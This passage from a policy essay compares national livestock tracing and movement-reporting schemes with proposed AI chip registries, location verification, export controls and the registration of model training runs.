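| Early 2018 | 57% | 80% | 85% |

Farmers' reporting barely improved between 2013 and 2017, so unfamiliarity with a new system can't be the main reason for their delays. Meat processors probably do better because they handle cattle all day and have scanners and office staff, while a farmer may sell animals only a few times a year. The jump in early 2018 covers three months at most, and it came after *Mycoplasma bovis* had made tracing a national concern. The percentages presumably leave out movements that were never recorded, so they overstate how well every group reports.

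Late reporting is at least easy to measure, because each record contains both the date of the movement and the date it was entered. OSPRI's review suggested using these dates to penalise late reporters automatically. According to the European Parliament's summary, the EU's auditors found in 2004 that national databases held data on registration delays but governments did not use it for enforcement.

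Companies that sell AI chips resemble meat processors more than farmers. They already record serial numbers for stock control and warranties, so honest delays in reporting should be a smaller problem. But if one honest report in seven is still late, as with New Zealand's meat processors, a smuggler's missing report will look like an ordinary delay for weeks.

### Who reports, and what the form asks

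In 2003, English sellers and buyers reported each movement separately and did not name each other, so when only the seller reported, staff did not know whom to telephone. The National Audit Office called this separate reporting a major cause of the anomalies in the database. Each anomaly took about ten minutes to clear, and clearing the backlog would have taken one person about 180 years.

Having each party name the other on the form is a small change that would let officials see many more movements in full. Suppose each party reports on time with a probability of 80%, roughly the British rate, and the two are independent. If neither names the other, officials need both reports to see the whole movement, and they will have both on time in 64% of cases. If each names the other, one report is enough, and officials will have at least one on time in 96% of cases. At New Zealand farmers' rate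 of 57%, the figures are 32% and 82%. Real traders are not fully independent, and the change does not help when both agree not to report.

Governments have tried several arrangements.

| Who reports | Example | What happens if somebody fails to report |
|---|---|---|
| Seller and buyer separately, neither naming the other | England, 2003 | The database has half a movement |
| Seller and buyer separately, each naming the other | New Zealand, between farms | The remaining report still shows both ends |
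| Seller and buyer together | Some EU countries, 2003 | The database has nothing, but also no conflict to resolve |
| Receiver only | New Zealand, for cattle going to slaughter | The animal still appears to be on the seller's farm |
| Market, for both sides | Scotland | The farmers' own failures do not matter |
| Government staff at the market | Northern Ireland | The animal cannot leave |

If only the receiver has to report a movement and doesn't, officials have no sign that it took place unless they have another document to compare. The argument for receiver-only reporting is still sensible, because officials in an outbreak need to know where an animal is now, and the receiver knows. An animal that nobody has confirmed receiving is either still at its old farm or on a lorry. OSPRI's review preferred receiver-only to sender-only reporting and expected it to improve compliance by reducing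 farmers' work.

A British review in 2000 had recommended a similar system, in which the buyer would report both halves of a private sale and the market would report both halves of any sale that passed through it. Ending the duplicate reports would also have saved over £1 million a year in postage. Scotland adopted the rule for markets in 2001, but some farmers kept sending reports that the market had already sent for them, which created a new kind of error.

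Electronic reports were not always more accurate than paper ones. In 2003, 25% of postal applications for British cattle passports contained an error or a gap, compared with 33% of those sent by e-mail and 1% of those made through the government's website. The website checked each entry as the keeper typed and refused anything incomplete or obviously wrong, whereas an e-mail could contain the same mistakes as a letter. With an automated telephone line and other electronic reports, the Netherlands kept errors below 2% of reports. Its database headquarters had fewer than 40 staff, compared with around 700 in Britain, partly because the Dutch herd was smaller and passed through markets less often.

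For chips, the receiver-only rule could work well if the seller stayed responsible for each chip until the buyer accepted it in the registry. Honest sellers would then press slow buyers to accept their chips. But a smugglers' front company would accept chips promptly, so the rule would mostly improve reporting by honest traders.

The Northern Irish rule that no animal could leave until the paperwork was done also has a possible counterpart for chips. Newsroom America reported that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans a stricter bill next year. Under that bill, an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and could not connect until somebody had verified it. A buyer who failed to register a chip would therefore be unable to use it.

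### Movements that need no report

Some movements are missing because the rules exempt them. The clearest case is Britain's linked holdings, between which keepers did not have to report movements. The rationale was that cattle grazing on several fields under one manager mix constantly, so vets may as well treat them as one herd. Farmers still had to record the movements in their own registers, and in return for the exemption they accepted that officials would restrict every linked holding if a serious disease broke out.

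The ministry had meant the exemption for land that cattle moved between daily. But it approved links much more widely, to fit the way farm businesses were organised, and some of the linked land was many miles apart. The original reasoning fails at that distance, because having the same manager does not give cattle a county away the same disease status as the main herd.

In New Zealand, a farmer who moved to another farm could keep the old location number, so the number identified a person as much as a place. A number could also cover several pieces of land, and the same land could have several numbers. OSPRI's review recommended using the government's land records to attach each number permanently to a location.

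A chip registry would need to exempt some moves, such as a technician moving a server across a room. Exempting all transfers within one company would be too broad, because a cloud company can ship chips between its data centres in different countries without selling them. A registry that recorded only sales would miss these shipments. Exempting only moves within a single site would keep to the original purpose of the British rule.

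### Gaps at the border

Cattle can also disappear from the records when they cross a border. When the auditors examined the system, about three million cattle a year, roughly 4% of the herd, moved between EU countries or in and out of the EU. The auditors concluded that the EU system could not guarantee that these animals could be traced. Nobody monitored the passports of cattle traded between EU countries, and the national databases exchanged no data.

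EU law had set no procedure for countries to exchange data. The databases also used different formats, and every attempt to reconcile them had failed. Governments disagreed about who counted as a keeper, when an animal needed its tag, and what should happen to its passport.

The law now provides for countries to exchange cattle data electronically. In 2004 the EU also introduced TRACES, an online system that official vets use to certify consignments of animals and that notifies the destination country they are coming. Officials therefore learn of the crossing, but TRACES does not merge the animal's histories from the two countries' databases. The law still requires a passport where two countries don't exchange data, so the old gap can evidently persist in places.

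Chips have one advantage here, because the manufacturer's serial number is the same in every country. National chip registries would still have to agree on who counts as the holder of a rented or leased chip, and how soon each side must report a shipment. Settling these questions would be much easier before several governments had built incompatible databases. Cross-border trade also accounts for far more than 4% of the problem for chips, since most leave the country that made them.

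### Cattle laundering in Brazil

The failures described so far could all happen without dishonesty. But some ranchers in the Brazilian Amazon "launder" cattle by moving them through an intermediate farm to hide that the animals grazed on illegally cleared forest.

From 2009, large meat companies promised prosecutors and environmental campaigners that they would stop buying from farms with illegal deforestation. They check the farm that sells to them against maps of cleared forest and official lists of offenders, but they don't check the farms where the animal lived earlier. A calf may be born on one farm, grow up on another and fatten on a third, and only the third sells to the slaughterhouse. A rancher with illegal pasture can therefore sell to a farm with a clean record, or own both farms, and the clean one then sells to the slaughterhouse.

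The movements may all be properly documented. Each consignment of cattle needs an official transit permit that states the animals' origin, destination, number, sex and approximate age. But the permit for the final journey names only the last farm, and meat companies have generally had no access to the permits for earlier journeys.

Even an official with every permit would have trouble tracing illegal cattle, because the permits count cattle in batches. Suppose 100 cattle from illegally cleared land join 400 others on a clean ranch, and 100 cattle later leave for slaughter. The permits cannot show whether the 100 sent to slaughter include all of the illegal cattle or none. In a cruder version of the fraud, the cattle go straight from the illegal farm to the slaughterhouse, but the permits falsely record a stop at the clean ranch. Officials can sometimes detect this by checking whether a ranch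 has sold more cattle than its pasture could feed.

In December 2024 the Brazilian government announced a plan to give every animal an individual number by the end of 2032. That would solve the problem of mixed batches if somebody records the numbers at every move and buyers can see the earlier moves.

### Chips resold through third countries

Chip smugglers use intermediaries in much the same way. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, told Tavenner that chip designers often do not sell directly to the final user. A chip may go from its designer to a server manufacturer, then a distributor, then a reseller, and each sale is another opportunity to divert it. Most of the advanced chips sold abroad never pass through the United States, even though American companies design them, so American officials have few chances to inspect them.

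AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes chips going first to shell companies in countries that face no export controls. In one case, Bloomberg found that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The first sale in such a chain can be legal and correctly reported, as can the first sale of a Brazilian calf.

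Cattle launderers in Brazil hide where the animals came from, whereas chip smugglers hide where the chips are going. Laundered cattle still arrive openly at a slaughterhouse, where a buyer or an inspector could demand their full history. The maker of a smuggled chip is known, but the final user has no reason to present the chip to an inspector. Better records of past sales could therefore do more against cattle laundering than against chip smuggling, because inspectors would still need some way to find a chip after its last recorded sale.

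The United States has responded partly by controlling exports to the intermediate countries. Since 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the agency considers the risk of diversion unusually high. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are made. This exemption is better than Britain's for linked holdings because it removes the need for permission but still requires a record.

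Legitimate traders bear some of the burden. A vice president of an American server company with customers in Malaysia complained that buyers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He supported the aim but worried about "vilifying an entire region".

### Finding a chip by timing its reply

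Checking a chip's location can reveal an unreported movement. Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET compared five ways to do this: in-person inspection, inspection by mail, inspection by video, inventory management software, and geolocation. Geolocation can use GPS, the networks a chip connects to, or the time a signal takes to reach the chip and return. They judged that only in-person inspection and signal timing are currently verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that every other method is too easy to defeat.

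A timed signal adds a stopwatch to the cryptographic identity check:

1. A trusted server near the chip's declared location sends the random number and times the signed reply.
2. The server multiplies half of the elapsed time by the speed of light. The chip cannot be farther away than the result.
3. The server repeats the exchange and keeps the shortest time, because network traffic can slow a reply.
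4. Other servers do the same from different places. Each draws a circle around itself, and the chip must be inside all of them.

Suppose a company has registered a chip in Singapore, and a server there receives the chip's signature two milliseconds after sending its question. Light travels 300 kilometres in one millisecond, so the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. A signal to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back. The method also catches a dummy machine in Singapore that forwards the question to a real chip in China, because the forwarded signal still has to travel there and back.

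CSET estimates that the method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light in an optical cable covers that distance and returns in about a third of a millisecond, so a slightly indirect cable route or a slow response by the chip is enough to make the estimate less accurate. IAPS considers the method much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and still precise enough for export controls. That seems right for telling Singapore from Shenzhen, but the method would not help an inspector decide which of two neighbouring warehouses to search.

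A fast, correctly signed reply to a location check shows that the chip is nearby, unless somebody has extracted its key. A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away or that the network is congested. Silence is just as ambiguous, and a smuggler who expects to fail the check can disconnect the chip. The check is therefore most useful when the rules treat continued silence as a reason to investigate.

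Feldgoise said location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, though nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. CSET recommends initially letting companies use any method that meets its four criteria.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips (often called neoclouds) would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. It gave no start date. The software uses server data and signal delays to assess whether chips are at their authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, about 0.5% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock.

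### The Chip Security Act

Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips, in May 2025, and that eight House members introduced their version on 15 May. The original proposal would have required chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists export certificates, regular check-ins with a server and authentication software as possible mechanisms.

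The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 is looser. The Commerce Department would choose among inspections, company statements and timed signals, and an exporter would need only one. The department would have a year to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the first version. Rehman calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the act passed, because the department would have two years to assess them and another two to decide whether to require them.

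Two other provisions matter more for a registry. One would require a report to the government whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. A missing signal would then have to be reported, which is necessary for a timed signal to be useful. The other would allow the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. This would create at least the export part of a chip registry, but the bill makes it optional. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that it should be compulsory. The experience with cattle supports that, because location reports are much less useful without a list of where the chips should be.

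The industry's trade association objects that tracking is untested and may be infeasible. Other critics fear government surveillance, or a repeat of the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the American government to read messages. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies convincingly that a location check does not involve reading anyone's data. It also says that the companies would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That does not quite match the March text, which would also require a report when a check merely failed to rule out diversion.

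The claim that tracking is infeasible now looks weak. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it. This is one lawmaker's account of a private conversation, and Foster favours the bill. But Nvidia's own announcement two weeks later supports his account. A company that requires its foreign customers to install location software can hardly think tracking is impossible, even if the law might require a more secure version.

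Congress seems likely to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence act, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Lawmakers moved in July to attach the bill and two other chip measures (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By October the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of the defence act (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate's banking committee, gave the last approval the three measures needed on 3 December, and negotiators expected to release the text within days (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). As of 5 December the Chip Security Act was not yet law, and its final wording could still differ from the March version. Senator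 Elizabeth Warren, who supports it, said that exported chips should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

### Renting a chip from abroad

Location checks can't detect who is using a chip remotely. A Chinese company that can't legally import certain chips can rent time on them in Malaysia and send its data and instructions over the internet. It can then train a model while the chips stay at their registered address and respond promptly to every location check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes this a central objection to tracking, because a chip in Singapore would have the same location whether it was serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

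A bull can father calves in another country through exported semen without leaving his farm, so even an accurate record of his movements doesn't show where his genes, or a disease, have gone. The second strain of *Mycoplasma bovis* probably reached New Zealand in imported semen. Authorities regulate semen as a separate product. Access to chips also needs separate rules, because people can use a chip from another country without moving it.

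The November 2026 export rule is an attempt at this. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant amounts of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including indirect owners. The rule does not cover commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media.

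"Significant" means more than 12 million points of processing performance, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). A chip's points are its speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it calculates with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, they could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, or a thirteenth of what 10,000 chips could do in that time. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

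According to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026), Nvidia has added its own conditions, telling foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. It also reportedly wants neoclouds to hand over lists of their customers, with the computing capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. The revenue condition is crude, since a large cloud company could meet it and still rent thousands of chips to Chinese customers. The customer lists are closer to what a registry would need, because they connect a chip to its user as well as its keeper.

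Like any self-reported record, these lists can be wrong or incomplete. A customer may hide its real owner from a cloud company, and a user who wants to stay below the limit can rent from several providers under different names. Officials could find that user's total only by combining the providers' records, much as they would need every permit to trace a calf in Brazil.

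## What makes farmers and companies comply?

Reporting a cow's movement has almost no direct benefit for her keeper. It helps only during a disease outbreak, and then mostly helps other farmers. Governments have therefore required the paperwork for things that keepers want, punished those who skip it, and tried to make it easier.

### No papers, no sale

British farmers complied mainly because markets and slaughterhouses could accept only cattle with matching tags and passports. A farmer with an undocumented animal risked losing the animal's whole value, typically hundreds of pounds, and the buyer was very likely to notice. Enforcement also cost the state little, because buyers did much of the checking.

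Compliance was weaker where the papers were worth less to the farmer. People in the trade told researchers working for the National Audit Office that sheep farmers complied less because sheep subsidies did not depend on each animal's identity. They thought the pig rules worked except for old breeding pigs, which sell for little. This is weak evidence, since the researchers interviewed only nine farmers and vets and held two group discussions. But it is consistent with the unregistered male dairy calves, which farmers never intended to sell.

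The slaughterhouse rule also enforced only what slaughterhouses checked. British staff compared an animal's tags with its passport, so an animal with a gap in its database record could still pass the check. In some other EU countries, official vets at slaughterhouses could look up each animal in the database and check its recorded movements for anomalies.

British inspectors visited 10% of farms a year. If they found errors, they could ban one animal or the whole herd from moving until the keeper corrected the records. In 2002–03 they imposed 826 restrictions on individual animals and 148 on whole herds. This penalty roughly fits the offence, because a keeper who wrote down a wrong date can get the ban lifted quickly, while one who can't explain where the cattle came from can't sell any of them.

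Prosecution was rare. Officials investigated 19 cases of deliberate error that year. Understating an animal's age might have earned a keeper a few hundred pounds, but one Somerset keeper had to pay £16,000, including costs, for misdescribing three cattle and for 21 other breaches.

### How much did fines achieve in New Zealand?

New Zealand is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of enforcement. The Ministry for Primary Industries and NAIT's *Joint National Animal Identification and Tracing (NAIT) Scheme Compliance Strategy* states that nobody enforced the scheme before the *Mycoplasma bovis* outbreak. By 2019 the ministry had enforcement officers across the country. Late that year the government raised the maximum penalty tenfold to NZ$100,000 and the standard fine to NZ$400 per animal. In 2021 the ministry prosecuted 18 people, issued 1,782 infringement notices and sent 2,372 written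 warnings.

Registration before an animal's first move rose from 60% in 2018 to 93% in 2022, but fines were not the only change. The scheme's managers also made the website easier to use, launched a mobile app, ran education campaigns and lent out tag scanners. The outbreak had shown farmers how bad records could hurt them. The Ministry for Primary Industries (2020) said that fines were "not the only driver", and there was no group of farmers without fines for comparison.

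Enforcement may deserve some credit, because registration, the duty the ministry enforced first, seems to have improved most. Overall compliance, which also covers other duties, rose from under 50% in 2017–18 to only about 68% in May 2022, and the ministry did not plan to step up action against unreported movements until 2023–24. However, registration is also easier to police. The database can flag an unregistered tag as soon as somebody scans it, but it has no record to flag when nobody reports a movement.

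The fines were probably too rare to persuade a farmer who weighed only the costs. About 400,000 unregistered animals a year were still being moved in 2021. The expected fine would have been less than NZ$2 per animal if each of the 1,782 notices had covered one of them, and about NZ$18 if each had covered ten. But farmers don't know these odds, and those who get a warning letter learn that someone is checking.

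Many farmers may have needed reminders more than threats of punishment. In a 2018 survey, 92% agreed they had a duty to other farmers to comply. Although 58% thought that farmers who did not comply should face prosecution, 72% preferred education until the system became easier to use.

From June 2020 the ministry could also penalise transporters for carrying untagged animals without an exemption. This gave transporters a reason to demand the paperwork before loading, much as a slaughterhouse does.

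### When subsidy checks went wrong

From 2000 the EU required governments to check farmers' subsidy claims against national cattle databases. Britain's database did not yet cover older cattle, so officials could not fully check that year's claims, and the European Commission penalised Britain £14 million.

The checks on the 2001 claims caused more trouble for farmers. Each claim covered 16 cattle on average, so problems with one animal in thirty could delay a much larger share of claims. By December 2002 officials had reduced or rejected 15% of claims, including nearly half of those for cows kept to rear beef calves. The planned cuts came to £14 million.

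Many farmers challenged the cuts. After the Commission clarified how to treat obvious errors, officials withdrew the penalties where a correction showed the farmer had not broken the subsidy rules. The final penalties came to £7 million, half the original figure. The government had meanwhile spent £4 million on extra staff to sort out the discrepancies.

Farmers with valid claims suffered too, because two-fifths of the 260,000 valid claims were not fully paid until after the target date, when the average lowland cattle and sheep farm had just made a loss two years running. The government agreed to pay almost £0.4 million in compensation. The next year, about a fifth of claims missed even an extended deadline.

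The checks gave farmers a strong reason to correct their records, but it was a mistake to tie money to the database before it was accurate enough and farmers could easily see what it contained. All ten EU countries that British officials visited in 2000 sent keepers statements of their records, but Britain did not plan to start doing so until the end of 2003.

### What does compliance cost?

Identifying and tracking England's cattle, sheep and pigs cost about £55 million in 2003, or just over £2 an animal. The government paid about £30 million of this and the industry £25 million. The 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak cost Britain over £8 billion, about 145 times the English system's annual cost. Nobody knows how much of such a loss the system would prevent, so the comparison does not prove it was worth the money.

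A review in 2000 estimated that staff at the cattle database spent two-thirds of their time correcting errors. The National Audit Office estimated that inaccurate records and paper reporting cost the government at least £15 million a year, including penalties from the European Commission.

The automated Dutch system suggests how much of this Britain could have avoided. Scaled up to the size of Britain's herd, its headquarters would have had about 100 staff, compared with Britain's 700. Some of that gap arose because Dutch trade was simpler and the Dutch system had no paper passports. But Holstein UK, a society that registers pedigree cattle for British farmers, cut its staff by two-thirds and its data costs by three-quarters when it replaced postal forms with a telephone service whose staff checked each entry during the call.

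Online forms therefore help keepers comply as well as saving money. A form that rejects an impossible tag number prevents an offence that an inspector might otherwise find later, so honest keepers have less to fear from penalties.

### Can a voluntary scheme work?

The United States tried a voluntary scheme first. It found its first case of BSE in December 2003, and the value of its beef exports fell from $3.2 billion that year to $551 million the next, according to Berry and Rumley of the National Agricultural Law Center. In 2004 the Department of Agriculture launched the National Animal Identification System, which was meant to trace any farm animal within 48 hours. Farmers could register their premises for free and then choose whether to number their animals and report movements.

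By September 2008, 40% of all premises had registered, but only 18% of those with cattle had (Schwager 2026, *Hi-Tech Hoops*). If those cattle farms were a random sample and traded with others at random, both buyer and seller would be registered in only about 3% of sales (0.18²). A registry with so few members is of little use in an outbreak, which gives everyone else less reason to join. The department abandoned the registry in 2010.

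Its replacement, introduced in 2013, is compulsory but applies only to dairy cattle, sexually intact cattle at least 18 months old, and rodeo and show cattle, and only when they cross state lines. Schwager explains that the federal government based the requirement on its power over trade between states. The rule covers only 11% of the national herd. Most young beef cattle are exempt, although huge numbers of them cross state lines on their way to feedlots.

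The 2024 rule requiring electronic tags did not extend the requirement to other kinds of cattle, but it still led to a lawsuit. R-CALF USA (2026), a ranchers' group, and its allies called the rule an unauthorised and expensive mandate. They also argued that the department had justified electronic tags on the grounds that scanning saves time and reduces errors, yet the rule does not require anybody to scan them. That criticism is fair, though an official can still scan the tags in an emergency.

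In September 2025 the court dismissed the ranchers' claim that the department could not use the law's penalties to enforce the rule, but allowed them to pursue their claim that the department had not properly justified it. In June 2026 the court paused the case for settlement talks, initially until 31 August, and left the rule in force. Opponents have also turned to Congress, where *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–22* (Hageman, 2026) proposed cancelling the rule and banning any similar one. The department had dropped an earlier plan for electronic tags after ranchers sued in 2019 (Brown, *RFID Ear Tag Federal Lawsuit Dismissed*).

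Uruguay met much less resistance when it made individual tracing compulsory for all cattle. Foot-and-mouth disease had closed its export markets in 2001. *Mandatory Livestock Traceability as a Catalyst for Knowledge Intensive Services in Uruguay* (Rius, 2015) reports that the government and the industry agreed that better tracing would help to win them back. Farmers tested the electronic tags in a voluntary pilot, and parliament passed the law in 2006, with deadlines running to 2010. The prospect of higher prices under special EU and American import quotas helped to persuade farmers.

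The United States had lost export markets too, so a trade shock does not guarantee a strong registry. Uruguay depends far more on beef exports, while American ranchers sell most of their beef at home. Uruguay also had a head start because its farmers had filed annual herd declarations since the 1970s. Rius thinks it mattered that the government presented tracing as a public good and consulted farmers on the details.

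Canada already requires cattle to have tags, and in 2023 it proposed that keepers also report movements. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2026) paused the plan in January 2026. Some farmers had wrongly believed it was already in force, according to The Western Producer's *Traceability regulations on hold, for now* (2026). The Canadian Cattle Association's *CCA Statement on Proposed Federal Livestock Traceability Regulations* (2026) supported tracing in principle but said it could not be "onerous for producers".

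In June the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2026) dropped its plan to require new movement reports for cattle and bison. It still plans new rules for pigs, sheep, goats and deer, and wants slaughterhouses to report within 7 days instead of 30. Canada will therefore have more complete records of where cattle die than of their earlier movements.

### What farmers object to

Cost is the most common complaint. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that electronic tags would cost about $26 million a year. A tag reader can cost up to $2,000, though ranchers do not have to buy one. Small farms can't get the discounts that large ones get. In response, the department gave out more than 22 million free tags before the rule took effect, but it has not promised to pay for tags in the long run.

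Ranchers also worry about who will see their data. Animal rights activists might obtain addresses through freedom of information requests, and hackers might steal them. The four largest meat packers, which account for 85% or more of market purchases, could use leaked herd data to push down prices. Supporters reply that the law exempts confidential business information from public requests, though a court could still demand it. The main cattle association wants a private, industry-run database. That would keep the data away from the government, but the people running it might trade on what they saw.

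As a compromise, the abandoned American scheme would have let states and private companies hold the movement records, with federal officials able to ask for them only in cases such as a disease emergency or a positive test. This protects privacy better than a central database but makes it harder to look for missing records before anything has gone wrong.

The third objection is liability. A rancher may fear a lawsuit over a disease that turns up after the animal has left the farm. Good records could make such a claim easier to bring, but they could also show that the animal caught the disease somewhere else. If only a few farms registered, they would be the easiest to blame.

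### Which levers would work on chip owners?

Cost is a much weaker objection to registering chips than to registering cattle. Britain's cattle database cost about £28 million in 2002–03, or a little over £3 per animal, which is about 0.6% of the value of a £500 animal. The same share of a $30,000 chip would be $180 a year, which ought to pay for a good registry.

Inspection should also be easier for AI hardware than for livestock, because much of the world's supply is in large data centres owned by a few companies. An agency could visit every very large site each year instead of sampling one in ten. These companies already have inventory systems and compliance staff, so they have less excuse than a farmer for poor records.

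A ban on moving cattle mainly hurts the farmer, but switching off a large cloud company's chips would also hurt the hospitals and banks that rent them. Regulators would be reluctant to do it, and the company would know that. A better equivalent of the cattle ban would be to stop the company from receiving or transferring chips until it corrected its records, while letting its installed chips run.

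A fine would have to be very large to deter smugglers. Epoch AI's central guess was that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, and fewer cases end in a penalty. If smugglers have a one-in-four chance of being fined and keep their profit either way, the fine must be more than four times the profit. Prison sentences and bans on future purchases may therefore matter more.

Many data centres receive tax breaks and public contracts, which are roughly comparable to farm subsidies. A government could make these conditional on accurate registry entries. Given the British experience, it should first show companies their records and give them time to correct mistakes.

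Inspectors would see commercial secrets, such as how many chips a company has and who rents them. Cloud companies would not want a registry run by their chip supplier or competitors, for much the same reason that ranchers distrust meat packers. Chip and cloud companies also have plenty of political influence, and even Canadian cattle farmers, who are far more scattered, stopped a movement registry before it started.

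### Is there a slaughterhouse for chips?

The slaughterhouse is a good checkpoint because farmers can eat only some of their herd and have to go there to earn money from beef. A company can use all of its chips' computing time itself without selling anything, so a checkpoint for chips must control something the company continues to need.

| Possible checkpoint | What the holder needs | How a smuggler could avoid it |
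|---|---|---|
| Next purchase | More chips from the manufacturer | Use a new front company each time |
| Servicing | Repairs and replacement parts | Use spare chips or an independent repairer |
| Software updates | New features and security fixes | Keep the old version or copy the new one |
| Cloud access | Rented computing time | Own the chips |
| Expiring licence | Permission for the chip to keep running | Defeat the chip's security |

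A manufacturer could refuse to supply a customer that can't account for its earlier chips. This should work well on large cloud companies, which buy every year, and it needs no new hardware. Nvidia has reportedly taken a step in this direction by demanding customer lists before it allocates chips. The threat wouldn't deter a front company that buys once and disappears, so the manufacturer would also have to limit first orders.

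Repair staff could check a chip's cryptographic identity before servicing it. But if, say, 5% of chips failed each year and a smuggler never sent any for repair, 86% would still work after three years, and by then newer models would have overtaken them. Checks at repair would produce some leads but would enforce a registry slowly.

Withholding software updates from a chip's owner would be more of an inconvenience than a ban, because a chip usually keeps working without the latest software. A legitimate customer could also pass the owner a copy. Withholding security fixes might even harm innocent people whose data is on the machine.

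Cloud companies could check the identity of large customers, and the law could forbid them to rent out unregistered chips. These measures would keep smuggled chips out of the legal rental market and catch some users whom location checks miss. They would not affect a company running smuggled chips for its own use.

Under a system of expiring licences, a chip would run only with a current, digitally signed licence. It would get a new one only if its registry entry was in order and it passed a location check. This is the nearest equivalent of the slaughterhouse, because owners could not earn anything from a chip without a valid licence. Representative Bill Foster's planned bill would require some kind of licence.

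With a 90-day licence, a smuggler who moved a chip straight after renewal could have almost enough time for a 90-day training run. A 30-day licence would stop that run about a third of the way through. But with a shorter licence, a fault in the licensing system would shut down honest data centres sooner. A grace period would protect them, but it would also give smugglers the same extra time.

Licences would also need secure hardware that many existing chips probably lack, and whoever controlled the signing key could switch off other countries' data centres. Foreign buyers might reasonably prefer a less capable chip without that risk. A government could start by making new purchases conditional on good records, which requires much less trust, and reserve licences for new chips going to places where diversion is common.

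## Can a training run be registered?

Even a complete chip registry would not show what anyone had trained. Training runs would need their own register, and they are harder to register than chips or cattle. An inspector who doubts a calf's entry can go and look at the animal, but a training run ends within months. It leaves behind a file of weights, some logs and an electricity bill, while the chips move on to other work. A regulator therefore has to collect evidence during the run or rely on the developer's account of it.

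### What counts as a model's birth?

The start of a model is less clear than the birth of a calf. Developers usually do small experiments first, then a long training run called pre-training, in which the model learns general abilities from a huge body of data. They then fine-tune it, training it further on less data for particular skills or behaviour, and may keep releasing new versions for years.

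Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins when the large pre-training run starts, and everything its developer later does to it counts as part of the same model. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A model therefore keeps one identity for life, as a cow does, and a developer can't restart the count of training compute by renaming the model. But two versions released a year apart can share an entry and still behave very differently, so a regulator looking for the versions with a certain flaw would need version numbers too.

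A different rule applies when another company changes the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that company takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute, and even then it has to document only the changes. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a company could add 9 × 10²⁴ without taking on any of these duties. If three companies did this in turn, each comparing only its own work with the original, the final model would have taken nearly twice the original compute, and none of the three would have had to report it.

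California adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and other material changes to that of the original run, according to *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. This makes a series of small changes harder to hide, but a company that fine-tunes another company's model has to find out how much compute was used to train the original.

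Parentage is more complicated for models than for cattle, because the British database needs one field for a calf's mother, while a model can have any number of parents. Some developers merge models by averaging their weights, and the Commission then counts the compute used to train all of them. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an older one, and the Commission leaves out the compute used to train the older model. A developer could therefore use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model and 5 × 10²⁴ to train a smaller one on its outputs, and the smaller one would count as below the EU's threshold.

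A useful birth record would list the models that were merged separately from the teachers used for distillation, because they pass on different things. A merged model may inherit hidden flaws from its parents' weights, while a distilled one picks up whatever its teacher's answers reveal. The developer knows the parents at the time of training, but anyone who wants to identify them later has to test the finished models.

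### Which laws require a report?

The EU's AI Act contains the closest equivalent to birth registration. If a model can do a wide range of tasks and took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies have to reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before pre-training begins. A developer can therefore report a run before it starts, whereas a British farmer has until a calf is 27 days old to register it.

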